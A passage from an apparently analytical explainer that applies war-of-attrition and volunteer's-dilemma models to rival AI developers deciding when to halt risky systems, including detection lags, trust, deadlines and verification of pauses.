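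If the cautious developer is still running its system a moment after the start, the careless developer's estimate of the chance that its rival is committed rises from 1 percent to 32 percent. From then on, the careless developer again halts four times as fast as the cautious one, but this paradox applies only to the 3 percent of cases that get past the start. Because most standoffs end immediately, the total chance of disaster is under 0.1 percent, compared with 2 percent in the ordinary mixed equilibrium.

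The cautious developer usually halts at once even when committed types are rare. If each side has a 10 percent chance of being committed, the cautious developer halts at once 82 percent of the time. If that chance is 0.1 percent, it does so 99.4 percent of the time.

A reputation for stubbornness can offset a weak position, but the cautious developer would need a strong one. If the careless developer is thought 1 percent likely to be committed at the outset, the cautious developer must be thought 32 percent likely for the two to be evenly matched. When two developers are otherwise identical, but one is 2 percent likely to be committed and the other 1 percent, the second halts at once half the time. Gieczewski points out that if one side has a minute chance of being committed and the other has none, the side with none must surrender immediately.

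It is hard to believe that a company would give up a valuable lead because of a difference that nobody could measure. The general point about imitation is more convincing than the exact odds, and it doesn't require anyone to be irrational. Myatt reports that Fudenberg and Tirole assume some firms might stay profitable forever even if their competitor never leaves. An AI developer whose monthly income exceeds its expected monthly loss from disaster is in the same position, and a less profitable developer could imitate it. Rivals might also believe that some developer will never stop for reasons unrelated to income, which makes it harder to trust anyone's promise to halt.

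### Why the weaker side may keep waiting

If the weaker side gives way at once, long standoffs should be rare. Myatt recognises this as a problem for the theory, because economists use the war of attrition to explain real delays. He suggests that a weaker player may hold on, hoping new information will make it look stronger.

In Gieczewski's model, both sides can see conditions changing. The cost of fighting rises for one side when it falls for the other, as it might for two ride-sharing companies whose market shares move during a price war. Each side fights until conditions become bad enough for it, then surrenders. The game has a single equilibrium in which either side can win, and in some cases the contest is certain to last for a while. When conditions change extremely slowly, the stronger side wins at once unless the two are evenly matched.

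This delay has a different cause from the delay in a game with private information. Gieczewski notes that a company that credibly revealed its finances could end a price war based on bluffing, but would not affect one in which both sides were hoping for better luck. Two AI developers that showed each other their honest estimates of the danger might therefore keep going if each thought its next model or funding round would put it ahead.

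Ramos-Mercado's *Reasons for Peace* models a war with reputation, news from the battlefield, and the risk that fighting destroys what the two sides are fighting over. The weaker side tends to concede at the outset. If it doesn't, the war continues until news arrives, and then either one side gives way immediately or a new war of attrition begins. An AI standoff could follow this pattern, with long quiet periods and a burst of decisions after each major release or accident.

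A weaker developer might also try a partial halt, such as stopping training while it keeps selling its existing models. In Gieczewski's model, a partial concession helps only if it weakens the rival's reason to fight more than the conceding side's own. This can't happen if both sides value everything at stake equally. In a reputational model, the rival might take the concession as a sign that a full surrender is coming.

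### What makes a developer weaker

A developer with more to lose from a disaster is weaker, other things being equal. A large company with many profitable businesses, for example, may fear a disaster more than a start-up that has little besides its AI system. A developer's estimate of the hazard matters as much as the size of its potential loss, so a developer that puts the hazard at 2 percent a month has half the strength of an otherwise identical rival that puts it at 1 percent. Income from running the system makes a developer stronger by offsetting what it expects to lose by waiting.

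The effect of a lead is less clear. A developer with a small lead gives up little by halting, which lowers its V and makes it weaker. But a developer far ahead might be able to halt for months and still lead, so its V could be small too. A laggard could gain a lot if the leader halted and let it catch up. V depends on how much each developer's position would improve if the other halted instead of it, and leaderboard rank is only a rough guide to that.

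Public promises can also affect which side halts first. Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) models an international crisis as a war of attrition in which leaders suffer politically at home if they back down in public. This penalty, called an audience cost, grows as the confrontation continues. In the model, the side with the stronger domestic audience, such as a democracy, is less likely to back down. Differences in military power and in how much each side cares about the dispute have no direct effect on who backs down once the crisis has begun.

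An AI developer could create an audience cost by promising its investors or its government that it will never stop. Suppose two developers start with a V of 10 and an X of 100, and one then makes such a promise and would lose 5 by breaking it. Halting first is now worth 5 less to that developer, so its V rises to 15 and its X falls to 95. Its strength increases from 10 months to almost 16.

Whether the promise helps the developer that makes it depends on the theory. In the mixed equilibrium it backfires, because the rival's concession rate falls from 10 to 6.3 percent a month and the developer that made the promise halts first 61 percent of the time. With a 1 percent chance of commitment on each side, as in Abreu and Gul's approach, the rival halts at once about 82 percent of the time. Anyone who advises a developer to make such a promise is therefore assuming that the mixed equilibrium is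 wrong.

A promise to halt, by contrast, lowers a developer's strength. If a developer has promised to stop once its systems become dangerous, and loses 0.5 a month in trust by running them anyway, its strength falls from 10 months to 6.7. Under the refinements, that makes it more likely than its rival to halt first, which may be what its safety staff intended. It also gives the rival a reason to welcome the promise and not to make one itself.

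These calculations assume that audiences punish broken promises. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* describes two long-running disputes among political scientists, over whether leaders suffer for backing down and over how to measure this. The same doubt applies to companies. Investors who would have punished a developer for halting in January might welcome a halt in June, after a frightening accident, and the developer's promise never to stop would then give it little extra strength.

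## The volunteer's dilemma and the number of rivals

The standoffs so far have mostly had two developers. If a single halt ends the danger, the standoff is a volunteer's dilemma. With five developers, each has more reason to wait because any of the other four might halt instead, but there are also more developers that could halt.

### When one halt is enough

A single halt can end the danger when the danger comes from two systems reacting to each other. For example, two automated cyber-defence systems might each treat the other's countermeasures as an attack and escalate until someone switches one of them off. One halt is less likely to be enough when more systems are involved. Five systems form ten pairs, and six of those pairs remain after one developer halts its system.

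One halt can also protect everyone by giving the others information. Shapira and Eshel (2000), in *On the Volunteer Dilemma I*, quote the biologist Richard Dawkins on emperor penguins that hesitate at the water's edge because a seal may be waiting to eat them. If one penguin dives in, the rest find out whether there is a seal. A developer that gave up a valuable product because of its own test results would similarly give its rivals more convincing evidence than a warning that required no sacrifice. But the rivals would have to believe that it halted because of those results and not because it was short of money.

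Halting is much less like volunteering when each system could cause a disaster on its own. If five systems each have an independent 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, halting one system lowers the total risk only from 67 to 59 percent.

### Diekmann's one-shot model

The sociologist Andreas Diekmann introduced the game in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). Each of N players decides once whether to act, without knowing what the others have decided. If anyone acts, every player gets a benefit b, and each player who acted loses c, which is smaller than b. If nobody acts, they all get nothing.

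Acting is worthwhile only for a player who thinks the others probably won't. The game has N equilibria in which exactly one player acts, but identical players who can't communicate have no way to choose between them. In the mixed equilibrium, each player abstains with probability q. Acting gives b − c for certain, while abstaining gives b unless all the others abstain too, so it is worth b(1 − q^(N−1)) on average. The two are equal when

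q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1)).

The chance that nobody acts is q^N, or (c/b)^(N/(N−1)). If the cost is a fifth of the benefit, each of two players abstains 20 percent of the time, and nobody acts 4 percent of the time. With five players, each abstains 67 percent of the time, and nobody acts 13 percent of the time. As the group grows, the chance that nobody acts approaches 20 percent.

Diekmann connects this with the "diffusion of responsibility" that the psychologists Darley and Latané described in 1968 in their study of why bystanders fail to help in emergencies. However, *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (Diekmann, 1993) reports experiments in which people volunteered more often than the formula predicts.

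Each player expects b − c, the same as from acting for certain, so the players gain nothing from the option to leave the job to others. They would do better if they all followed whichever rule was best for everyone to follow, an idea known as superrationality. With five players and the same costs, each would then abstain 45 percent of the time, and the chance that nobody acted would be under 2 percent. This isn't an equilibrium, because a player who expected the others to follow the rule would have only a 4 percent chance of being needed, and so would abstain.

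Sharing the cost doesn't always help. *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* (Bergstrom, 2012) shows that larger groups are still more likely to do nothing when only one of the volunteers has to act. In *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025), the cost falls steeply as more people volunteer, and a larger group can then be more likely to act. The cost might fall in this way for developers that halted together, since they would lose fewer customers to each other.

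### The running example with more rivals

Developers can usually wait to see what their rivals do. Sociologists call this version of the game the volunteer's timing dilemma. *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Weesie, 1994) points out that waiting makes sense only if players can observe each other. Players who can't will volunteer immediately or not at all, as in the one-shot game.

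Shapira and Eshel study a group that faces a constant risk of a catastrophe that would kill them all, until one member ends it by taking an extra risk alone. In the notation used for AI developers, their equilibrium concession rate is

h = λX/((N − 1)V).

A developer with four rivals gains V if any of them halts, so each rival needs to halt only a quarter as often to keep it waiting. The chance that disaster comes before any halt is

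(N − 1)V/((N − 1)V + NX).

With the running example's payoffs and a hazard rate of 1 percent a month, the results are:

| Developers | Each one's concession rate per month | Average length of standoff | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 4.8 months | 4.8% |
| 3 | 5% | 6.3 months | 6.3% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 7.4 months | 7.4% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 8.3 months | 8.3% |
| Very many | Near 0% | 9.1 months | 9.1% |

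Wang (2022), in *N-Player War of Attrition with Complete Information*, finds the same pattern in a war of attrition with ordinary waiting costs. Adding players gives each one a stronger incentive to wait, and having more players who could end the contest doesn't fully offset this. However many rivals are added, the risk stays below twice the two-player level, and more than half of the possible increase is reached with five developers.

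The same developers would be safer if they had only one chance to halt and disaster was certain unless at least one of them did. By Diekmann's formula, the chance that nobody halts would then be 0.8 percent with two developers and 5 percent with five. The option to wait therefore adds danger, especially in small groups.

Shapira and Eshel also find that each player's chance of survival does not depend on the size of the group. In a larger group, a collective disaster is more likely, but each player is less likely to be the one who takes the extra risk, and the two effects cancel. A developer in the running example likewise expects a payoff of 0 whether it has one rival or nine. People outside the industry would not bear the burden of halting in any case, so adding rivals only raises their chance of disaster.

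The table assumes the prize, V, stays the same as the number of developers grows. In a crowded market, each developer may have a smaller share to lose by halting. If V is 4 instead of 10 when there are five developers, the chance of disaster is 3.1 percent, which is lower than with two developers and the original prize. The prize would also shrink if one halt persuaded the others to stop soon after, because outlasting the first to halt would then gain them little. With five developers and a V of 1, the chance of disaster is 0.8 percent.

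### Who volunteers when everyone's payoffs are known

When the players differ, the mixed equilibrium produces the same paradox as in the two-player game. Diekmann imagines three bystanders, only one of whom can swim, watching someone drown. In the mixed equilibrium, the swimmer is the least likely to jump in. Diekmann thinks it much more realistic that the person who loses least by acting will act, because everyone can see that this person is the obvious choice.

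A third player can also rule out the equilibrium in which everyone randomises. For example, a second careless developer might join the cautious developer with an X of 400 and the careless one with an X of 100, where all three have a V of 10. The cautious developer will wait only if its rivals' combined concession rate is at least 40 percent a month. But if either careless developer conceded at a rate above 10 percent, the other would wait, so together they can supply at most 20 percent. Wang finds that this can happen whenever there are three or more players and the weakest are too weak. The paradox doesn't disappear completely, since one careless developer could never halt while the other and the cautious developer randomise.

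*Toilet Cleaning and Department Chairing* (Bilodeau and Slivinski, 1994) gets a more sensible answer by adding a final date. Its examples include chairing a university department and getting up at night for a crying baby. Near the end, volunteering is no longer worth the trouble because too little time remains to enjoy the benefit. The person who would reach this point last volunteers immediately.

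The reasoning works backwards. Suppose the danger to the three developers will disappear by itself after 24 months, and any developer still running then gets 10 if nobody has halted. For a careless developer, halting is worthwhile only if at least 9.5 months of danger remain, so it will never halt after month 14.5. The cautious developer would still be willing to halt until month 21.5. If nobody has halted by month 14.5, the cautious developer knows that neither rival ever will, so it halts. Shortly before month 14.5, the two careless developers would therefore rather wait for the cautious one to halt than halt themselves, so it already cannot expect either of them to halt and does so itself. Repeating the argument for earlier and earlier dates shows that the cautious developer halts on the first day.

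Other things being equal, the volunteer in this model is the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost, the one who is most impatient for the benefit, or the one who will enjoy it for longest. People may also care who does the job, but this doesn't change who volunteers as long as each person would rather anyone else do it than do it themselves. For example, a developer might strongly prefer that one rival halt rather than another, but this wouldn't affect which one halts.

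Bilodeau and Slivinski argue that this outcome is the most plausible one even without a final date, because it holds for any final date, however distant. Myatt's work on two-player games agrees, finding that a distant time limit also leads the weaker side to give way. But the backward reasoning depends on everyone knowing everyone else's payoffs, which is a strong assumption for competing AI companies.

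### Who volunteers when costs are hidden

In *Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing*, Bliss and Nalebuff (1984) study people who all value a public good equally but know only their own cost of providing it. In their equilibrium, people with higher costs wait longer, so the person with the lowest cost volunteers first. Bilodeau and Slivinski object that, as with two players, there are other equilibria in which anyone might volunteer.

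If developers follow the symmetric equilibrium, hidden differences between them can remove most of the extra danger from having more rivals. The table compares three versions of the running example. In the middle row, each developer's X is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 200. In the bottom row, each developer's V is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 20. The averages are the same as in the original example.

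| Chance of disaster before anyone halts | 2 developers | 5 developers | 10 developers | Very many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical developers | 4.8% | 7.4% | 8.3% | 9.1% |
| Hidden disaster losses | 4.4% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| Hidden prizes | 3.1% | 2.5% | 1.6% | Near 0% |

Each developer still waits longer when it has more rivals. A developer with an X of 160 plans to wait about five weeks with one rival and five months with four. But a larger group is also more likely to include a developer that is unusually willing to halt. With very many developers, the risk depends almost entirely on the most willing one. If prizes vary, some developer will have almost nothing to lose by halting, so the risk falls towards zero. If only disaster losses vary, even the most worried developer has an X of about 200 and a prize worth waiting for.

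Weesie similarly concludes that with enough uncertainty about costs and benefits, larger groups may be more likely to produce the public good. This depends on the players really differing from one another. If AI developers have similar investors, business models and beliefs about the danger, the top row may be a better guide.

### When several developers have to halt

Suppose five developers are racing and the danger will end only when three of them have halted. In *The Generalized War of Attrition*, Klemperer and Bulow (1999) study contests of this kind between firms that each know only their own value of winning. The outcome depends on whether a firm that quits keeps paying until the contest ends.

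If halting ends a developer's costs, all but one of the necessary halts happen immediately. Two of the five developers, the ones with the smallest prizes, would halt at once, and the remaining three would wait for one more halt. Wang explains that a developer planning to halt tomorrow bears another day's costs but can win only if three rivals halt before then. This is so unlikely that the developer would do better to halt today.

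If firms keep paying their full costs until the contest ends, even after they quit, each firm's exit time doesn't depend on how many firms have to leave or on what the others do.

Levin illustrates the difference with a faculty meeting that can't end until five people have agreed to join a committee. Most of the places fill quickly if volunteers may leave the room immediately, but not if they have to stay and pay attention. Volunteers might also have to stay but be allowed to do other work, which reduces their cost without removing it. With three exits still to come, halving the cost after quitting makes the first exit come four times as fast, and cutting it to a tenth makes it come 100 times as fast.

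A halted AI developer can stop spending money on the race, but its rivals' systems could still harm it. If that danger is the main harm from the standoff, the developer is like a volunteer who has to stay in the room and stay attentive. Halting before the others does not make it safer, so the model does not predict a quick first round of halts. The developer may even lose more each month than it did before halting, because it has also given up its income. If halting raises its monthly losses by 50%, Levin's formula implies that the first of three halts takes 2.25 times as long as it would if those losses stayed the same.

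Early halts can also weaken the pressure on the remaining developers to stop. Suppose each of five systems adds 0.2 percent a month to the hazard rate, a disaster would cost each developer 100, and each earns 0.5 a month from running its system. With all five running, each developer's expected loss from disaster is 1 a month, twice its income. If three halt, the expected loss falls to 0.4 a month, and the last two have no reason to stop. A hazard of 0.4 percent a month adds up to a 21 percent chance of disaster over five years, and the three developers that halted are exposed to it too.

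## Slow detection and distrust between rivals

A halt can change a rival's behaviour only once the rival knows about it. A developer that stops training more advanced models may look the same from outside for months, because it still sells its existing models and its data centres still draw power. If the danger lasts until both developers have halted, this delay in detection can determine whether either halts.

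In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two identical firms that each advance a technology at a constant speed. A firm that halts ends development permanently. It keeps selling the technology it already has, but its profit falls as its rival pulls ahead. The risk of disaster lasts until both firms have halted, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

### How far the race goes when halts are visible

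Suppose both firms have reached technology level t. If one of them advances slightly while its rival stands still, its profit rises by some proportion, but it also risks losing everything at the hazard rate λ(t). The ceiling, τR, is the first level at which the gain no longer exceeds the risk:

τR = the lowest t at which D log π(t, t) ≤ λ(t).

Here π is a firm's profit, which depends on its own technology and its rival's. The term D log π(t, t) is the proportional rise in profit from one more unit of the firm's own technology when both firms have technology t.

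If each firm sees the other's halt immediately, no equilibrium goes past this ceiling. Once one firm halts there, the other will too, because going further isn't worth the risk even against a rival that has stopped for good. Each firm therefore knows that its own halt will end the race at once. Continuing would at best let it advance while its rival stands still, which is no better than halting. In the basic model's terms, the prize V is zero at the ceiling, so the firms have no reason to fight a war of attrition.

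The race also goes at least as far as a monopolist would take the technology. Within these limits, either one firm halts first and the other follows later, below the ceiling, or both halt together at the ceiling. They always halt together there if halting first at any earlier level would leave a firm worse off.

A ceiling on the technology doesn't guarantee safety. In one example, the firms compete for market share. When they are level, further progress raises a firm's profit at a rate of 0.8, with 0.3 coming from a better product and 0.5 from taking the rival's customers. The hazard rate starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.4, so it reaches 0.8 after 3.5 units of progress. The chance of disaster on the way there is 78 percent. Without competition for customers, the firms would halt when the hazard rate reached 0.3, and the chance of disaster would be 22 percent.

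### What a detection lag changes

Fudenberg and Koh then assume that a firm learns of its rival's halt only after a random lag, which averages 1/ω, where ω is the detection rate. Past the ceiling, a firm halts as soon as it learns that its rival has. Until then, the firm that halted first loses profit to its advancing rival, and both remain exposed to disaster.

Their main example uses constant rates and puts the ceiling at zero, so the firms would do best to halt together at the start. The unit of time is arbitrary, but a year is convenient:

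- r = 0.1 is the discount rate (not the monthly income r in the basic model), which makes profit a year from now worth about 10 percent less than profit today.
- λ = 1 is the hazard rate, which means a 63 percent chance of disaster in a year of racing.
- α = 0.5 is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit.
- β = 0.25 is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it.

These values break one condition stated in the paper, that r must exceed α − β, but all the payoffs below are still finite.

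Suppose each firm now earns 1 a year. If both halt immediately, each can expect a total of 1/r = 10. If both race forever, each can expect 1/(r + λ − α + β) = 1.18, because a disaster will probably end its profits soon. A firm that halts alone and whose rival never halts can expect 1/(r + λ + β) = 0.74. The payoff from halting first lies between 0.74 and 10, depending on how quickly the rival finds out.

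| Average detection lag | Chance that the rival finds out before a disaster | Payoff from halting first | Payoff from halting second, on learning that the rival has halted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 3% | 0.96 | 2.1 |
| 15 years | 6% | 1.18 | 2.5 |
| 1 year | 50% | 4.7 | 6.9 |
| 1 month | 92% | 9.1 | 9.6 |
| 1 week | 98% | 9.8 | 9.9 |

Halting first is better than racing forever if the detection rate is above

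ω̄ = rα/(λ − α + β) = 0.05/0.75 = 1/15,

which means an average lag of less than 15 years. With a longer lag, racing forever is an equilibrium. Neither firm gains by halting if it expects the other to continue, and a disaster is then certain to happen eventually. Halting together at the start is also an equilibrium, so slow detection makes an endless race possible but not inevitable. With a lag shorter than 15 years, both firms halt in finite time in every equilibrium of this example, unless a disaster comes first.

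The threshold is this lenient because racing is worth so little at such a high hazard rate that even a 1 in 16 chance of the rival responding in time makes halting worthwhile. If the hazard rate were 0.6 instead of 1, the average lag would have to be under 7 years for halting to be worthwhile. A firm can be right to halt even if it will probably still face disaster. With an average lag of one year, disaster strikes before the rival finds out in half of all lone halts.

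When detection is fast, the firms are in a war of attrition in which halting second is only slightly better than halting first. With a one-month detection lag, the difference is about 0.5. Each month that both firms keep racing lowers each firm's payoff by about 0.6, so neither can gain by holding out for long.

Fudenberg and Koh prove that with fast enough detection, the expected overshoot past the ceiling is at most of order 1/ω, so it shrinks roughly in proportion to the lag. By their formula, a one-week lag in this example limits the average overshoot to five months and the chance of disaster to about 35 percent. With a one-day lag, the limits are 15 days and about 4 percent. These limits are for the worst equilibrium, and the formula gives none if the lag averages more than about 20 days.

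### Doubt about whether the rival would ever halt

A firm may also doubt that its rival would respond to a halt. In the last part of the model, each firm either is rational, with the payoffs above, or never halts. If p is the probability that a rival is rational, the prior odds that it is rational are ℓ = p/(1 − p).

In reputation models such as Abreu and Gul's, a small chance that one side will never concede can make the other concede sooner. Between rivals running a dangerous AI system, the same chance can prevent either from halting, because the danger continues even if only one of them refuses to halt.

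Two rational firms can end the race by halting together on an agreed date, or one can halt first and wait for the other to find out. Either way, a firm that halts gives up 1.18 − 0.74 = 0.44 if its rival is the type that never halts. It will halt only if the benefit of halting against a rational rival, multiplied by the odds ℓ, is at least 0.44.

Faster detection makes halting first more attractive, because the rival responds sooner. But it also makes a firm that has agreed to a joint halt more tempted to keep running until it has proof that its rival has halted. Against a rational rival, the firm loses 10 − 6.9 = 3.1 by waiting for proof when the detection lag is one year, but only 0.4 when it is one month.

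The results fall into three zones:

- With low trust, neither plan is worth the risk. Both firms race forever in every equilibrium, even if both are rational.
- With medium trust, rational firms can halt together, but neither would go first. A joint halt and an endless race are both equilibria.
- With high trust, halting first is worthwhile, so an endless race is no longer an equilibrium. The chance that two rational firms race forever is at most (ℓ̄/ℓ)², where ℓ̄ is the odds at which halting first breaks even.

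Fudenberg and Koh show that speeding up detection can do harm at first and then help, using odds of 0.09 that the rival is rational, which is an 8 percent chance. Each plan in the table works only if its figure is at least 0.44.

| Average detection lag | Joint halt: odds × cost of waiting for proof | Halting first: odds × gain over racing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.48 | 0.13 | Joint halt or endless race |
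| 1 year | 0.28 | 0.32 | Endless race only |
| 6 months | 0.17 | 0.46 | Halting first is worthwhile |

The joint halt stops being an equilibrium when the detection rate rises above about 0.43 per year, an average lag of 2.3 years. It becomes worthwhile for one rival to halt first only when the rate rises above about 1.79 per year, an average lag of just under seven months. Improving monitoring to a rate between these two therefore removes one way to end the race without making the other possible.

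This harmful range exists only for some levels of trust. In the example, the chance that the rival is rational has to be between about 7 and 12 percent. With a hazard rate of 0.6, it would have to be between 34 and 42 percent, which is easier to imagine between two real companies. Outside these limits, faster detection may still undermine a joint halt, but it doesn't create a new gap in which an endless race is the only equilibrium.

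Fast detection also favours having one side halt first. In the original example, with a one-month detection lag, a firm should agree to a joint halt only if it is at least 52 percent sure that its rival is rational, but it needs to be only about 5 percent sure to halt first. However fast detection becomes, the threshold for halting first never falls much below 5 percent, so a firm always needs some trust in its rival.

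The guarantee in the high-trust zone is weak near the zone's border. With odds of 0.09 and a six-month lag, the probability that two rational firms race forever could still be up to 90 percent. If each firm thinks the other is as likely as not to be rational, and the lag is one month, that probability is at most 0.3 percent.

### More firms and systems already running

The argument for a ceiling also works with more than two firms, if each can see the others halt. Fudenberg and Koh prove the results on lags and trust only for two firms. More rivals would probably make trust harder, because a single firm that never halts can keep the danger going. If a developer is 90 percent sure that each of four rivals will halt, and their decisions are independent, it is only 66 percent sure that all four will.

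Their model also assumes that only the most advanced firm's development is dangerous. An online appendix considers a hazard that rises with the number of firms still developing. The ceiling then depends only on the hazard one firm would create alone, because that is the only hazard a firm faces when deciding whether to continue after all the others have halted. In the market-share example, if each firm creates as much hazard as the leading firm did before, the ceiling stays the same, but the hazard doubles while both firms are still developing. The chance of disaster before both reach the ceiling rises from 78 to 95 percent.

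The appendix also covers danger that persists after development ends, as it might with AI systems already in use. The hazard then stays at the highest level it has reached, even after everyone halts. Halting prevents the danger from growing but doesn't remove any of it, so the condition for the ceiling becomes

D log π(t, t) ≤ λ′(t)/(r + λ(t)),

where λ′(t) is how fast the hazard rises as the technology advances. If the hazard is high but no longer rising, the right-hand side is zero and there is no ceiling, because a firm that halts gives up profit without becoming any safer. In the market-share example, the right-hand side never reaches 0.4, while the gain from progress is 0.8 when the firms are level. There is no ceiling in that case either.

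If the danger persists after a halt, rivals may also have no reason to halt together. In the example with constant rates, two firms that halt together but still face the full hazard each expect a payoff of 1/(r + λ) = 0.91, less than the 1.18 from racing forever. Halting together is better than racing forever only if it removes more than a quarter of the hazard.

If the danger comes mainly from systems already running, developers would have to withdraw those systems as well as stop training new ones, and they would lose the income that makes a joint halt worth 10 in the example. Fudenberg and Koh count a disaster as zero profit, so a company with no other income would gain nothing by withdrawing all its systems. In the basic model, such a company can still have a reason to withdraw them, because a disaster is worse for it than going out of business.

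The appendix assumes that firms see each other's halts immediately. It doesn't cover how a detection lag or distrust would change these results.

### Pauses that either side can end

Fudenberg and Koh treat a halt as permanent because rebuilding a firm's teams and infrastructure might be very expensive. If a developer can restart, halting is less risky, since it can resume when it discovers that its rival is still running. But the rival can also resume in secret, so each side needs to know that the other halted and has stayed halted.

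*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause together, one six months behind the other. The leader keeps its lead only if it can detect a secret restart and respond before the follower catches up. At the start of the pause, catching up would take 12 months, twice the original gap, because the follower has less to copy as it gets closer to the leader.

Both countries' computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later advances faster. The time it needs to catch up falls to 8.6 months if it starts a year into the pause and 5.7 months if it starts two years in, even though the visible gap hasn't changed. Inspectors who need ten months to detect cheating would be fast enough for a programme that starts on the first day but too slow for one that starts a year later.

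With Gan's payoffs, inspectors can deter the follower from cheating if they have a 32 percent chance of discovering a violation within the first 12-month window. Even an average detection time of 31 months would achieve that. A follower that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time.

As the catch-up time shrinks, deterrence needs more monitoring. After 18.9 months, the monitoring costs more than the countries gain from the pause. Halving the monitoring cost extends this limit to 31.8 months, but if the leader needs two months to restart, the limit falls to 10.9 months. Closer rivals have less time. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it can catch up in 4.4 months at the start, and no agreement is worthwhile at the original monitoring cost. Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so these figures are not forecasts.

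Deterrence also depends on a believable threat to restart. If a race carries an 80 percent risk of catastrophe, as in the scenario behind Gan's model, the leader would at first rather stay paused than restart when a rival cheats. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous. Until then, monitoring cannot deter cheating. In *Racing to Ruin*, by contrast, a more dangerous technology makes cooperation easier, because a firm that detects its rival's halt will halt too.

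### How quickly could a rival confirm a halt?

Detection could be fast at data centres that a developer has declared and inspectors can monitor. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) proposes a power meter outside the operator's control. Large training runs alternate about once a second between intense computation and communication between chips, which draws less power. The meter picks up this rhythm even when the rhythm's speed drifts.

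Kimpson and colleagues tested eight ways to hide training from a power meter, and only extreme variation in the amount of work per step defeated the detection method. The best version hid up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but the method still detected at least 87 percent of these runs over a full day. In small-scale training, hiding this way took 93 to 267 percent more computation to reach the same result. The power data came from simulations, and other workloads with a similar rhythm could cause false alarms. If the method works as well in real data centres, monitors could usually detect training at a metered site within days.

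However, meters that show no activity at known sites can't prove that a developer has halted everywhere. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that a developer could split a large training run across several smaller data centres that look harmless. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance and treats covert projects as a separate category. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests looking for hidden sites through inspections, information from data-centre suppliers and whistleblower programmes. Inspectors would struggle to find training spread over many small sites, but whistleblowers or records of who holds each chip might reveal it.

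No one has published an estimate of the average time it takes to confirm that a developer has halted everywhere. That time probably depends more on hidden sites than on how fast the meters work. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that a report of a halt is always true. If a developer could fake a halt by moving its training elsewhere, its rival would have reason to keep running despite the report.

Building the verification system will also take time. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the more effective methods take at least two years to develop. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that countries could verify rules for AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. In Gan's main example, a pause stops being worthwhile after less than 19 months, even with monitoring in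 place from the start. A country that waited for a pause before developing these methods could therefore finish them too late.

Secrecy may limit how quickly rivals can verify each other's halts. An article in War on the Rocks argues that each added assurance can expose strategically valuable information, while protecting that information leaves more uncertainty. Better analysis of monitoring data would help inspectors detect violations, but also learn things the agreement was not meant to reveal. A developer that had really halted might therefore still refuse the access its rival needs to confirm the halt quickly.

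## How deadlines and outside triggers end a standoff

With no deadline or outside trigger, a standoff ends only when a developer gives way or disaster strikes. A government might set a date on which both developers must halt, or threaten to punish them for running their systems past a certain date. An accident or a regulator's order might also stop both at a time neither could predict. Developers that expect such an ending will take it into account when deciding whether to halt earlier.

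The rivals' choice depends mainly on whether they do better by reaching the ending than by halting first. In the running example, halting first is worth 0, outlasting the rival is worth 10, and disaster is worth −100. The hazard rate is 1 percent a month, and the chance of disaster without a deadline is 4.8 percent.

### A date on which both developers halt

Suppose both developers will have to halt on a known date, and halting together is worth J = 5 to each, half of what a sole winner would get. A developer that waits for the date gets 5 if no disaster happens first and loses 100 otherwise. With s months to go, waiting is worth

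105e^(−0.01s) − 100.

This is more than 0, the payoff from halting now, when s is less than 100 ln(1.05), or about 4.9 months. So nobody halts voluntarily in the last 4.9 months. Before then, each developer halts at the usual rate of 10 percent a month.

The table gives the chance of disaster for different dates and different values of J.

| Time until the joint halt | J = 2 | J = 5 | J = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
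| 3 months | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 4.9 months | 3.2% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 7.7 months | 3.9% | 4.8% | 7.4% |
| 12 months | 4.4% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| 24 months | 4.7% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| No date | 4.8% | 4.8% | 4.8% |

With J = 5, a date three months away reduces the risk to 3.0 percent, but a date 12 months away has no effect. With J = 8, a date 7.7 months away raises the risk to 7.4 percent, even though a joint halt is better for both developers than it is with J = 5.

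This happens because the risk both developers take while waiting cancels out the promised gain. If the date is 7.7 months away, each has a 92.6 percent chance of gaining 8 and a 7.4 percent chance of losing 100, so each has an expected gain of 0, the same as if it had halted on the first day. A larger J would make them willing to accept even more danger.

The same accounting explains why the risk stays at 4.8 percent when J = 5. Every safe ending then gives the two developers a total of 10, whether one gets it all or they share it, and a disaster costs them 200. If their expected total is zero, one standoff in 21 must end in disaster. They do better than they would by halting at once only if the date is less than 4.9 months away, because they then don't have time to use up the whole gain.

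Safety work also becomes more useful when the deadline is near. In the open-ended game, halving the hazard leaves the total risk unchanged, but if both developers must halt in three months, it lowers the chance of disaster from 3.0 to 1.5 percent.

A joint halt is much more valuable when a single halt leaves one dangerous system running. If the residual risk is 20 percent, halting first is worth −20, so neither developer will halt alone if a joint halt is less than 27 months away. Waiting for a joint halt in 12 months carries a total risk of 11.3 percent, compared with 23.8 percent without a deadline, provided that the joint halt removes all the danger. In this case, a government that discouraged early halts would make everyone safer.

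### When the rivals differ, or hide their fears

The mixed equilibrium with a joint halt date exists only if both developers start to prefer waiting at exactly the same time. Hendricks and colleagues conclude in *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information* that this equilibrium is therefore likely only between identical players.

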